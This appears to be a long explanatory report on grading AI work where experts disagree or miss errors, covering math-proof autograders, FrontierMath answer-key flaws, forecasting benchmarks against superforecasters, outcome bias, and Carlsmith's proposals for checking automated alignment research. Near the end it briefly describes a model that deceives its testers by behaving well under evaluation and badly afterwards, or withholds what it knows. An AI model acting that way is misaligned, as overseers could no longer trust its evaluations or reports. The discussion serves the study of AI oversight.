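DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is closest to the experts', but only because many of its errors cancel out. It passed about 40% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed about 12% of those they had passed. GPT-5.2 Pro agreed most closely with the experts across the ten subjects, but the experts had failed about one in six of the proofs it passed. That may be good enough for comparing two models, but a mathematician could not rely on GPT-5.2 Pro's approval alone when building on a proof.

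The direction of the errors depended on the subject. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 too high and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis accept proofs that leave familiar steps unstated, while the autograders required every step to be written out. Combinatorics proofs more often require a new construction, and the autograders rewarded proofs that merely looked rigorous.

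The autograders may have been generous in combinatorics partly because the proofs there were much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 27.3% of the problems, compared with 100% in differential equations, and a grader that gives almost everything high marks will look most generous where the work is weakest. Still, the autograders gave credit to polished but faulty arguments, much as the untrained Qwen judge did with philosophical critiques. HealthBench's autograder did better, agreeing with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

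More detailed instructions did not help much. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric that told it to penalise advanced theorems used without derivation, its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.67 instead of 0.69. The experts had graded with the first rubric, so the second was unlikely to improve the match, but if GPT-5.2 Pro had followed it closely, the correlation should have dropped further. GPT-5.2 Pro had also drafted the rubrics, which the experts then revised, so its scores may have been somewhat closer to theirs than they would be with rubrics from elsewhere. Newer autograders may miss fewer errors than any of these.

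### Errors in the experts' answer key

A benchmark can avoid grading proofs by asking only for a final answer. FrontierMath does this with several hundred unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days, but the answer is usually a number or formula that a program can compare with the correct one.

The key turned out to be much less reliable than its authors had thought. In May 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carries the notice). People then reviewed the problems thoroughly. The revised version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Since 338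 remained, the original set had 350:

(135 + 12) / 350 = 42%

The hardest problems, called Tier 4, were about as bad as the others, with 19 of 50 corrected or removed.

According to systems-analysis.ru, a secondary source, another mathematician had already reviewed each of these problems without knowing who wrote it. A further check of 35 problems had then found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions, so at most 23% of the sample had either flaw. Expert reviewers seem to have missed many errors that were found once a model could solve the problems well enough to dispute the answer key. An AI-assisted review may still miss an error that both the model and the problem's author make.

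If every flaw had been a wrong answer in the key, a mathematician who answered every problem correctly would have scored only 58% on the original benchmark. The true effect was probably smaller, since some flaws may have concerned wording. But a model could have lost points for correct answers, and anyone reading its score would have taken those for the model's mistakes.

Mathematicians could settle each dispute by working through the problem, but nobody can do that for a philosopher's rating of an argument or a lawyer's view of a memo. A model that disagrees with the expert in those fields is therefore marked wrong. If 42% of the answers in a legal benchmark's answer key reflected misconceptions that most lawyers share, a model that had absorbed them would score 42 points higher than one that was always right.

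The 42% figure shouldn't be applied unchanged to other fields. FrontierMath's problems are exceptionally difficult, and a single slip ruins a numerical answer, whereas rating an argument 0.6 instead of 0.7 does little damage. But experts in other fields also miss things. One rater of philosophical arguments moved much closer to the group's eventual view just by rereading her own ratings. Where there is no way to audit the answer key, a second review by independent experts is the best available substitute, though FrontierMath is a reason to expect that they will miss things.

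### More proofs than anyone can read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written on 372 groups of related results. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, in International Business Times, reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published what it judged significant. A panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings.

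Checking all 722 manuscripts would take a specialist more than 14 years of full-time work at 40 hours each, which is optimistic for research mathematics. Few people are qualified to read any particular one. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

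Having a Lean proof doesn't make a manuscript readable. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that if certain famously hard problems have no fast solution, then no fast algorithm can find even a good approximate answer to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the claim that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper so badly written that it was impossible to read "without AI help". She used GPT-6 Astra to piece together claims scattered across it.

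OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but other reports credit outside experts.

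Mathematicians have reached few verdicts on the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Quanta reported about a third for the original release, so OpenAI may have added formal proofs since, or the two may have counted differently. Nobody has finished reading the work, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable. He also expects some errors, possibly serious, among the proofs without a Lean check. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, because without them outsiders can't tell how selective the release was.

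### The supply of qualified graders

When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao compared working with it to working with a mediocre graduate student. Huyen recalls people joking that if it already took one of the world's best mathematicians to assess a model, nobody would be left to assess the next ones. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in earnest in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. Tests of mathematical ability have gone from primary school arithmetic to research questions in about five years, and each new kind of test needed rarer specialists and lasted less time. Models took about three years to pass 90% on the arithmetic test. On FrontierMath, the best model scored under 2% at the test's launch in November 2024, but GPT-5.2 Pro had reached about 40% on the easier tiers by December 2025.

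Epoch's newest test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, has no answer key. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) ask models to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and Lean checks the result. No expert has to know the answer or read the proof, though Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, had to choose the problems for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68, a quarter of the test, according to Epoch AI (2026).

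Specialists are scarcest for the most important claims. In late October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain problems must be. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the small group examining it includes Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999. Checking this proof leaves them less time to check others. Ordinary papers are also competing for readers' attention. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

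Marro and colleagues propose to save experts' time by having them check only alleged errors. One model answers a question and others look for a specific mistake, such as a counterexample or a faulty line of algebra. If a panel of models disagrees about whether the mistake is real, a person decides only that point. The wrong sign in OpenAI's manuscripts would suit this method, because a specialist shown the line could confirm the error without reading the rest of the paper. An answer also loses if it leaves out so much that nobody can check it in a reasonable time, which would count against some of the 722 manuscripts.

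In a trial with eight models, the resulting rankings correlated well with those of conventional benchmarks, and they changed little when weaker models took over the human role. But an answer's survival shows only that the critics it faced did not refute it. If those critics miss the same kinds of errors as the autograders in QEDBench, a faulty proof that looks rigorous could survive without any person seeing it.

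## Forecasts, where events settle who judged better

Researchers can score a forecast against what eventually happened, without reading the argument behind it. They can therefore test human experts alongside the models instead of treating the experts' answers as correct. Predictions of experimental results allow a similar comparison, but public events such as elections and price changes offer many more questions, and psychologists have scored people's forecasts of them for decades.

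### The Brier score

Forecasters usually give probabilities, so a single event rarely shows who judged better. If someone gives rain an 80% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been reasonable. The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened, and researchers average it over many questions:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

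A forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event has an 80% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming to be certain would worsen it to 0.20, as would hedging with a forecast of 60%.

An average Brier score also depends on how hard the questions were, so two forecasters' averages are comparable only if both answered the same questions or someone has corrected for the difference in difficulty.

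### Political experts against simple rules

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) provides the best-known evidence that experts can be poor forecasters. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Many questions had three possible outcomes, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

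On average, the experts were about as accurate as someone who gave every outcome the same probability. They did better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing. But simple rules, such as assuming a recent trend would continue, were more accurate than the experts, and formal statistical models were more accurate still. The experts did about as well outside their specialty as within it.

Tetlock used a questionnaire to study how the experts thought. He sorted them into "hedgehogs", who explained most events with one big idea, and "foxes", who combined many ideas and changed their minds more readily, borrowing both terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. The foxes were more accurate, but both groups were less accurate than the formal models. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own field, perhaps because they knew enough to build a detailed story for whatever their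 theory predicted.

### How superforecasters became the baseline

In 2011, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a four-year tournament in which research teams forecast hundreds of world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. After each year, the project picked roughly the most accurate 2% of them, called them superforecasters, and had them work together in small groups.

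Among thousands of volunteers, some would finish near the top by luck, but lucky people should fall back the next year. According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next. Superforecasters could also tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

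Superforecasters earned their status through scored predictions, whereas most of the benchmarks in other fields recruit experts by their degrees and job titles. That makes superforecasters a good baseline, but they may not be better than specialists on every subject. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes subject-matter experts as often poor forecasters in their own area. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall in a 2022 tournament on long-term risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It compared them on the 38 near-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, so few that the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

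According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers who say that a model has reached superforecaster level usually mean that it matches the combined forecast of several experts. This is harder than matching a typical member of the group, because combining forecasts cancels out some individual errors.

### How ForecastBench produces and scores questions

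Tetlock also helped create *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the main benchmark that compares models with superforecasters. Its program gathers new questions every night from nine sources. Four are websites where people bet on events or estimate their probability, and these supply the "market" questions. The other five are databases, from which the program makes "dataset" questions by filling in templates, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. Each dataset question covers eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

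ForecastBench releases a set of questions every two weeks whose answers nobody knows yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. With a fixed set of past questions, they might be, because developers' stated cut-off dates can be wrong and later training can add newer information. Teams originally had 24 hours to submit forecasts on 1,000 questions, which made it impractical for people to answer them secretly by hand.

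Dataset questions get a score when their date arrives. Market questions may stay open much longer, so the original method scored them provisionally against the website's latest crowd estimate. If a model's forecast was 60% and the crowd estimate is now 70%, the provisional score is 0.01. If the event then does not happen, the final score is 0.36. Until the answer is known, the score measures agreement with other people's opinions, much as an expert benchmark does.

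For the human baseline, Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public in 2024. Each person forecast 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. The public had an hour, while the superforecasters had nine days and could discuss the questions during the second half. The median superforecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public's median and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was given the crowd's estimates for the market questions. The best model score without them was 0.136.

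### The claim of parity in 2026

Models overtook the public fairly quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the public's median forecast fell from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd in about a year, by October 2025. GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, scored 0.101, still well behind the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). These scores are corrected for difficulty, so they can't be compared with the 2024 ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later estimated that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

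In July 2026, a few months earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models that search for information and produce forecasts. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are compatible with parity but do not prove it, since the systems could still be slightly worse.

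ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, on which Epoch AI explains that 100 is perfect and 50 corresponds to an uninformed guess:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who always gave 70% to whatever turned out to happen would get an index of 70. In early July, the superforecasters still ranked first overall with 69.3, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by Lightning Rod, a company that builds forecasting models.

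The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, while new systems answer new questions every two weeks. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that improving machines are being compared with a fixed human baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that the comparison grows less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone. That seems overstated, given the discussion stage, but the superforecasters could not update their forecasts over the following weeks as they would for a client.

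To compare forecasters who answered different market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the market's own estimate from each forecaster's score. It then adds back the market's average score over all questions. In Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analyst recalculated the superforecasters' result from their 57 market questions with known answers:

0.0830 − 0.1003 + 0.0769 = 0.0596, for an index of 75.6

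The index had been 80.3 in April 2026. It had fallen by August because the market's average error rose as more questions resolved, which lowered everyone's index. None of the superforecasters' predictions had changed, but a reader who compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that the superforecasters had got worse.

### Forecasting skill and access to prices

ForecastBench gives forecasters the current crowd estimate with each market question. On a betting site, this estimate is a price. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 36 cents, bettors put the chance at roughly 36%. A model can therefore score well by repeating the estimate, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given.

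Dominus estimated how much of a score comes from the price. The figures are for August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price they saw, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the baseline models did little better than always answering 50%. With it, their forecasts were slightly less accurate than the price itself. These models have fewer research tools than the competition entries, but most competitors also did worse than the price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

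That correction is probably too strict for Cassi's system and the superforecasters, because other people had singled them out before Dominus tested them. Taken individually, both did significantly better than the price. The price in the question was ten days old by the deadline, so a forecaster could also have gained by looking up a newer one, but copying the newer price would have earned only 72.3. This is some evidence that the best system adds information of its own. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% looked about right.

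The analysis had no formal review, but its main point has some independent support. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes a forecasting system called BLF and compares it with several leading methods on 400 past ForecastBench questions. The comparison included a baseline with no language model, which gave the crowd's estimate for market questions and a historical average for the others. Only BLF did significantly better than this baseline overall. BLF's lead needs outside confirmation because its developers ran the test, but they had no obvious reason to make the baseline look strong.

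Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based estimates. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s percent. They were right, but this improved their Brier score very little, since a forecast of 92% would have scored 0.0064 against their zero. It would take many such decisions to show that they reliably beat the market.

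Beating the market price matters more than the total score to someone deciding whether to pay for forecasts. Published prices are free to look up, so a forecaster is useful mainly where no market exists or where the market is wrong.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, hides its professionals' forecasts from the AI systems, or "bots", that compete with them, so that the bots cannot copy those forecasts. It chooses the professionals, whom it calls Pros, for their record on the site and for explaining their forecasts clearly. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in the spring 2026 tournament, ten Pros answered 99 questions that the bots also answered. The ten bots that had done best on other questions formed the bot team, and each team's forecast was usually the median of its members' forecasts.

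For an event that happens, the head-to-head score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave 60% to an event that happened and the bots gave 49%, the bots would score about −20, which was their average in the second quarter of 2025. Their average in spring 2026 was −1.25, which is like giving 59.3% where the Pros gave 60%.

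| Tournament | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots have improved too much since mid-2025 for luck to explain it, but luck could easily explain the Pros' remaining lead. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that this lead was far from statistically significant in summer. Four of the ten Pros still scored higher than every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

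More reasoning seems to improve forecasts. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and each did better at the higher one. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3, on a scale where 0 is the average competitor. All eight pairs answered the same questions, so this is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be. In the 2025 tests on philosophical arguments, by contrast, extra thinking made little difference.

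### What the cup win shows

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, ahead of hundreds of entrants. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winner, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His system beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

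The win shows that a cheap system can outperform most human forecasting enthusiasts over a season, on questions about matters such as oil prices and a hantavirus outbreak. It doesn't show that AI is better than the best human forecasters, who may not have entered. The Pros' narrow lead that summer suggests AI and the best humans are close. Winning a season takes some luck, although three places in the top five are harder to attribute to luck than a single win.

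The cup's scoring may also favour machines because it gives most points to forecasts that stay closest to the truth for longest, and a bot can check the news more often than a person with a job. That advantage is useful to many users, but it comes more from persistence than from judgment. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, gives examples of this thoroughness from the company's system, which interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The writer considers the cups closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

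### Where models still trail

In 2024, models were especially weak at forecasting combinations of events. Suppose a recession has a 30% chance and a record high in the stock market has a 40% chance. Multiplying the two gives a 12% chance of both, but the true figure is probably lower because share prices tend to fall in recessions. Karger and colleagues multiplied the superforecasters' separate forecasts in this way, as if the events were unrelated, rather than asking them about combinations. The results were still more accurate than those of GPT-4o, the best model, with a Brier score of 0.076 against 0.130.

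Newer models may have overcome this weakness, but related problems persisted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, describes a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. Models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. Researchers at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind the best superforecasters.

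The spring Metaculus results also varied by type of question. The bots beat the Pros on numerical questions, with an average score of 3.47, but trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. There were only nine multiple-choice questions, so that gap may be due to chance.

People and AI systems have both done badly at forecasting AI itself. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous mathematical problems, that year. If OpenAI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, holds up, a 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. One miss doesn't prove that 5% was unreasonable, but Astral Codex Ten says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Starting from historical averages, which works well on most subjects,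 may work badly for forecasting AI.

### What outcomes cannot grade

The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months, and the 2024 comparison on ForecastBench covered forecasts of up to 180 days. People who forecast well over such short periods may not be good at predicting events decades away, as Tetlock's hedgehogs illustrate. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the writer asked a FutureSearch system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes, it put the chance at 7%, but nobody can score that forecast for more than a decade.

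Some conditional forecasts are never scored. A government might ask how many people will die with and without a vaccine mandate, but it will adopt only one of the two policies. The forecast for the other could be absurd without hurting the forecaster's score.

Even when the condition occurs, the outcome may not show what the condition caused, which is what the government cares about. For example, a bad economy might help the Democrats win an election and then continue after they take office. A forecaster could correctly predict a bad economy after a Democratic victory, even though the victory didn't cause it. To study cause and effect, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision, and replay it to see what difference that makes. It is unknown whether skill at forecasting these effects in the game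 carries over to real policy.

Scoring forecasts by their outcomes also doesn't test the forecaster's reasons. ForecastBench collects written explanations but scores only the probabilities. FutureSearch's system justified its 7% forecast by citing the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, 50 years of failed vaccine research, and people's likely reluctance to use preventive sprays for a mild illness. If the rate has not halved by 2040, the forecast's Brier score will be about 0.005. Someone who knew nothing about viruses and said 7% because ambitious projects usually fail would get the same score.

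## Checking by consequences and checking by argument compared

An outcome alone can't show whether a forecaster reasoned well. An expert who reads the reasoning may be able to tell, but may also approve of reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

### The case for consequences

A well-written answer may persuade every physician who reads it, but its style does not affect whether the patient recovers. This matters especially when checking language models, which may have learned what graders like as well as what is true.

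Outcomes can also reveal experts' mistakes, even those a whole profession shares. The political experts Tetlock studied made less accurate predictions than simple rules did, and their colleagues would probably not have discovered this by reading their essays. Experts who rated research proposals preferred a model's ideas to human ones, but that preference disappeared once people had carried the ideas out.

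### The case for argument

An expert can grade an argument without waiting for an outcome, even on a question that will never have one, such as whether humans have free will. Consistency tests can show that a model contradicts itself on such questions, but it takes argument to work out which of its beliefs is mistaken.

Argument can also show where a judgment went wrong. If a patient dies after treatment, the physician may have made a mistake or the patient may have been unlucky. A colleague who reads the notes and finds that the physician overlooked an allergy knows what to do differently next time.

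For the same reason, people can use argument to distinguish a sound decision from a lucky one. A man who drives home drunk and arrives safely still made a bad decision, and people can see that without waiting for an accident. Once they know how a decision turned out, they find it much harder to tell whether it was sound or lucky.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions. One described a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead.

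The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave it 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The two descriptions were otherwise identical, and both stated the 8% risk.

Anyone can assess this decision without knowing the result. If the man would live to 70 after surviving the operation, the operation gives him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years on average, compared with 10 painful years without it. His death would not make those figures wrong. A physician who makes the same choice for 12 such patients has a 63% chance of losing at least one.

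Across all matched pairs of cases, the students rated the successful decision higher 44% of the time and the unsuccessful one higher 9% of the time. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether they ought to take outcomes into account. Seven thought they should not and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored outcomes, but all four had favoured the successful decisions in their ratings.

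The students might have suspected that a physician whose patient died had missed something. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, ratings of the decision to gamble averaged 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Ratings of the decision to take the $200 also depended on the result of the gamble he turned down, averaging 15.1 when it would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

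These experiments used small groups of students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered replication of the first experiment, with 692 people, that supports the main finding.

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes relevant. If investigators don't know what NASA's managers knew before a space shuttle accident, the accident is a reason to suspect that they ignored a warning. Using the outcome is a mistake only when the judge already has all the information the decision maker had. Graders of language models often come close to having all that information, because they can read the same prompt as the model.

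The experiments also weaken the case for checking by argument, since the students had everything they needed to judge the reasoning and the result still influenced them. Experts can reliably tell sound decisions from lucky ones only if they grade the reasoning before they learn what happened. The reviewers of the finished research projects already knew the results, which may have affected how good they thought the original ideas were.

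### How many outcomes it takes

Luck matters less over a long series of judgments, but the series may have to be longer than people expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one judge is right 80% of the time and another 60%. You have a record of eight right calls out of ten, but you don't know which judge made them.

Each right call is 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33 times as likely from the better judge. Each wrong call is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 times as likely. For the whole record:

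(0.8 / 0.6)⁸ × (0.2 / 0.4)² = about 2.5

The evidence favours the better judge by only 2.5 to 1. If the record was equally likely at the start to be either judge's, the probability that it belongs to the better one is now about 71%. The weaker judge gets at least eight out of ten about one time in six, so a company that tried out 20 such judges should expect about three of them to do this well, and it might promote one of them.

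If the judge keeps being right 80% of the time, the evidence will reach 10 to 1 after about 25 calls. Smaller differences take far more calls to detect. You would need about 330 calls to get the same 10 to 1 evidence that a judge is right 80% of the time rather than 75%.

Forecasting benchmarks can supply that many questions, but a government makes few decisions about wars, and a company makes few about mergers. The calculation also assumes that the calls are independent, and ten forecasts that all depend on whether there is a recession provide little more evidence than one.

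A grader can sometimes learn more from one written argument than from many outcomes. Suppose that weak judges make a glaring error in 30% of their written analyses and good judges in 3%. One such error is then 10 to 1 evidence that the judge is weak, which is as strong as the evidence from 25 outcomes in the other direction. This inference requires knowing that such errors are more common among weak judges. The most reliable way to find out is to compare written analyses with outcomes in a field that has both.

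### Carlsmith's proposal

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) thinks that how people could check AI systems' research on making AI safe depends on what methods of checking are available.

Researchers can use experiments to check much of biology and physics, and much of alignment research too, including claims that a new training method makes a model less deceptive. Mathematicians and logicians can check their work with formal methods, by hand or by computer. Carlsmith calls research "conceptual" when neither experiments nor formal methods are much help and people can only think and argue about it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. In alignment, he includes work on overall strategy and on what it means for a system to be an agent.

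The term "conceptual research" describes how people can check the work, so even very abstract thinking doesn't count if there is a good test of it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. Futurism does count, because events will settle its questions too late for the people who have to act on the answers.

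Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating experimental and mathematical work but a much weaker one with conceptual research, where disagreements persist. He accepts that philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about the conclusions. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of rated arguments on this kind of agreement, but Carlsmith thinks philosophers still disagree enough about quality to make evaluation difficult.

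He proposes that AI systems first do a great deal of experimental research, which people can check, and that much of this research should be about how to check conceptual work. He suggests several experiments:

- Researchers keep a recent result in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other specialties, who could not judge such work alone, then try to reach the result with the model's help.
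- One model argues for a true answer and another for a false one, to see whether a person who doesn't know the answer can pick the true one.
- Researchers put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether people who had missed them can find them with AI help.
- A model trains on easy physics problems and then attempts harder ones whose answers are still known. How well it does gives some indication of how it would do on problems that nobody can grade.

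In each experiment, the researchers know the answer but act as if they didn't, so they can measure how well a method of checking works. But string theory may be a poor substitute for philosophy. Carlsmith considers it an open question how much such methods can achieve. He also warns that a model trying to deceive its testers could behave well in all these experiments and badly afterwards, so he considers methods for detecting deception essential.

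### Measuring the wrong thing

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that ordinary science already depends on conceptual work. He had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures without explaining why they differ. Wentworth thinks one group made a mistaken, unstated assumption about what its experiment measured.

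Somebody has to think of that explanation before anyone can test it. An AI system trained only to get repeatable results might therefore produce excellent measurements of the wrong thing. Wentworth suspects that some experimental alignment research already has this problem. Benchmarks can have it too, for example if a test meant to measure medical judgment mostly rewards long answers.

Carlsmith agrees that good experiments take conceptual thinking, but he defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it. Once somebody suggests that the two groups measured different things, scientists can design an experiment to test that. He also expects companies to work hard on this problem, because they can't automate biology without solving it.

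### Missing flaws

Wentworth's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a paper has overlooked an important idea. If the model names one, the researcher can usually check whether it matters, but if it replies that the paper looks fine, the researcher has no similar way to confirm that. Wentworth has found that models sometimes fail to mention a basic confusion in a theory he shows them. Rewarding a model for finding flaws that people can confirm doesn't reveal how many it misses.

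In his answer, Carlsmith sets aside models that deliberately withhold what they know. For other models, he thinks the problem is similar to getting good suggestions in any field, such as a more efficient design for a language model, which developers can test by training one. He therefore sees no special reason for the problem to be worse in alignment. Wentworth roughly accepts the comparison but is more pessimistic. If current training methods don't make models good at conceptual work, he expects those models to fail at ordinary science too, and the methods that eventually succeed may bring surprises.

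Carlsmith's comparison is little help to someone who needs to know whether a particular safety argument is sound. A developer who tries a bad design loses a training run and can start again, but Carlsmith points out that a developer who misses a flaw in a safety argument may not get a second chance.

Formal proof avoids the problem to some extent, since a computer that accepts every step has ruled out gaps in the logic. Elsewhere, researchers can at least estimate how much a reviewer misses by planting flaws, as Carlsmith suggests. Suppose that half of all papers have a serious flaw, and that a reviewer finds 90% of the planted flaws and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a paper still has a serious flaw after the reviewer approves it is:

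(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = about 9%

If the reviewer finds only half of the planted flaws, the chance is 33%. These estimates assume that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. People can plant only the kinds of mistake they already understand, so the estimates are probably too optimistic for flaws that involve an idea the whole field has overlooked.

### From fields with outcomes to fields without

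A simpler way to decide whether to trust a model on uncheckable questions is to look at its record on checkable ones. People often judge each other this way, as when they ask a successful investor for career advice. The inference is sound only if both kinds of question require the same ability and the model still uses that ability when nobody can catch its mistakes.

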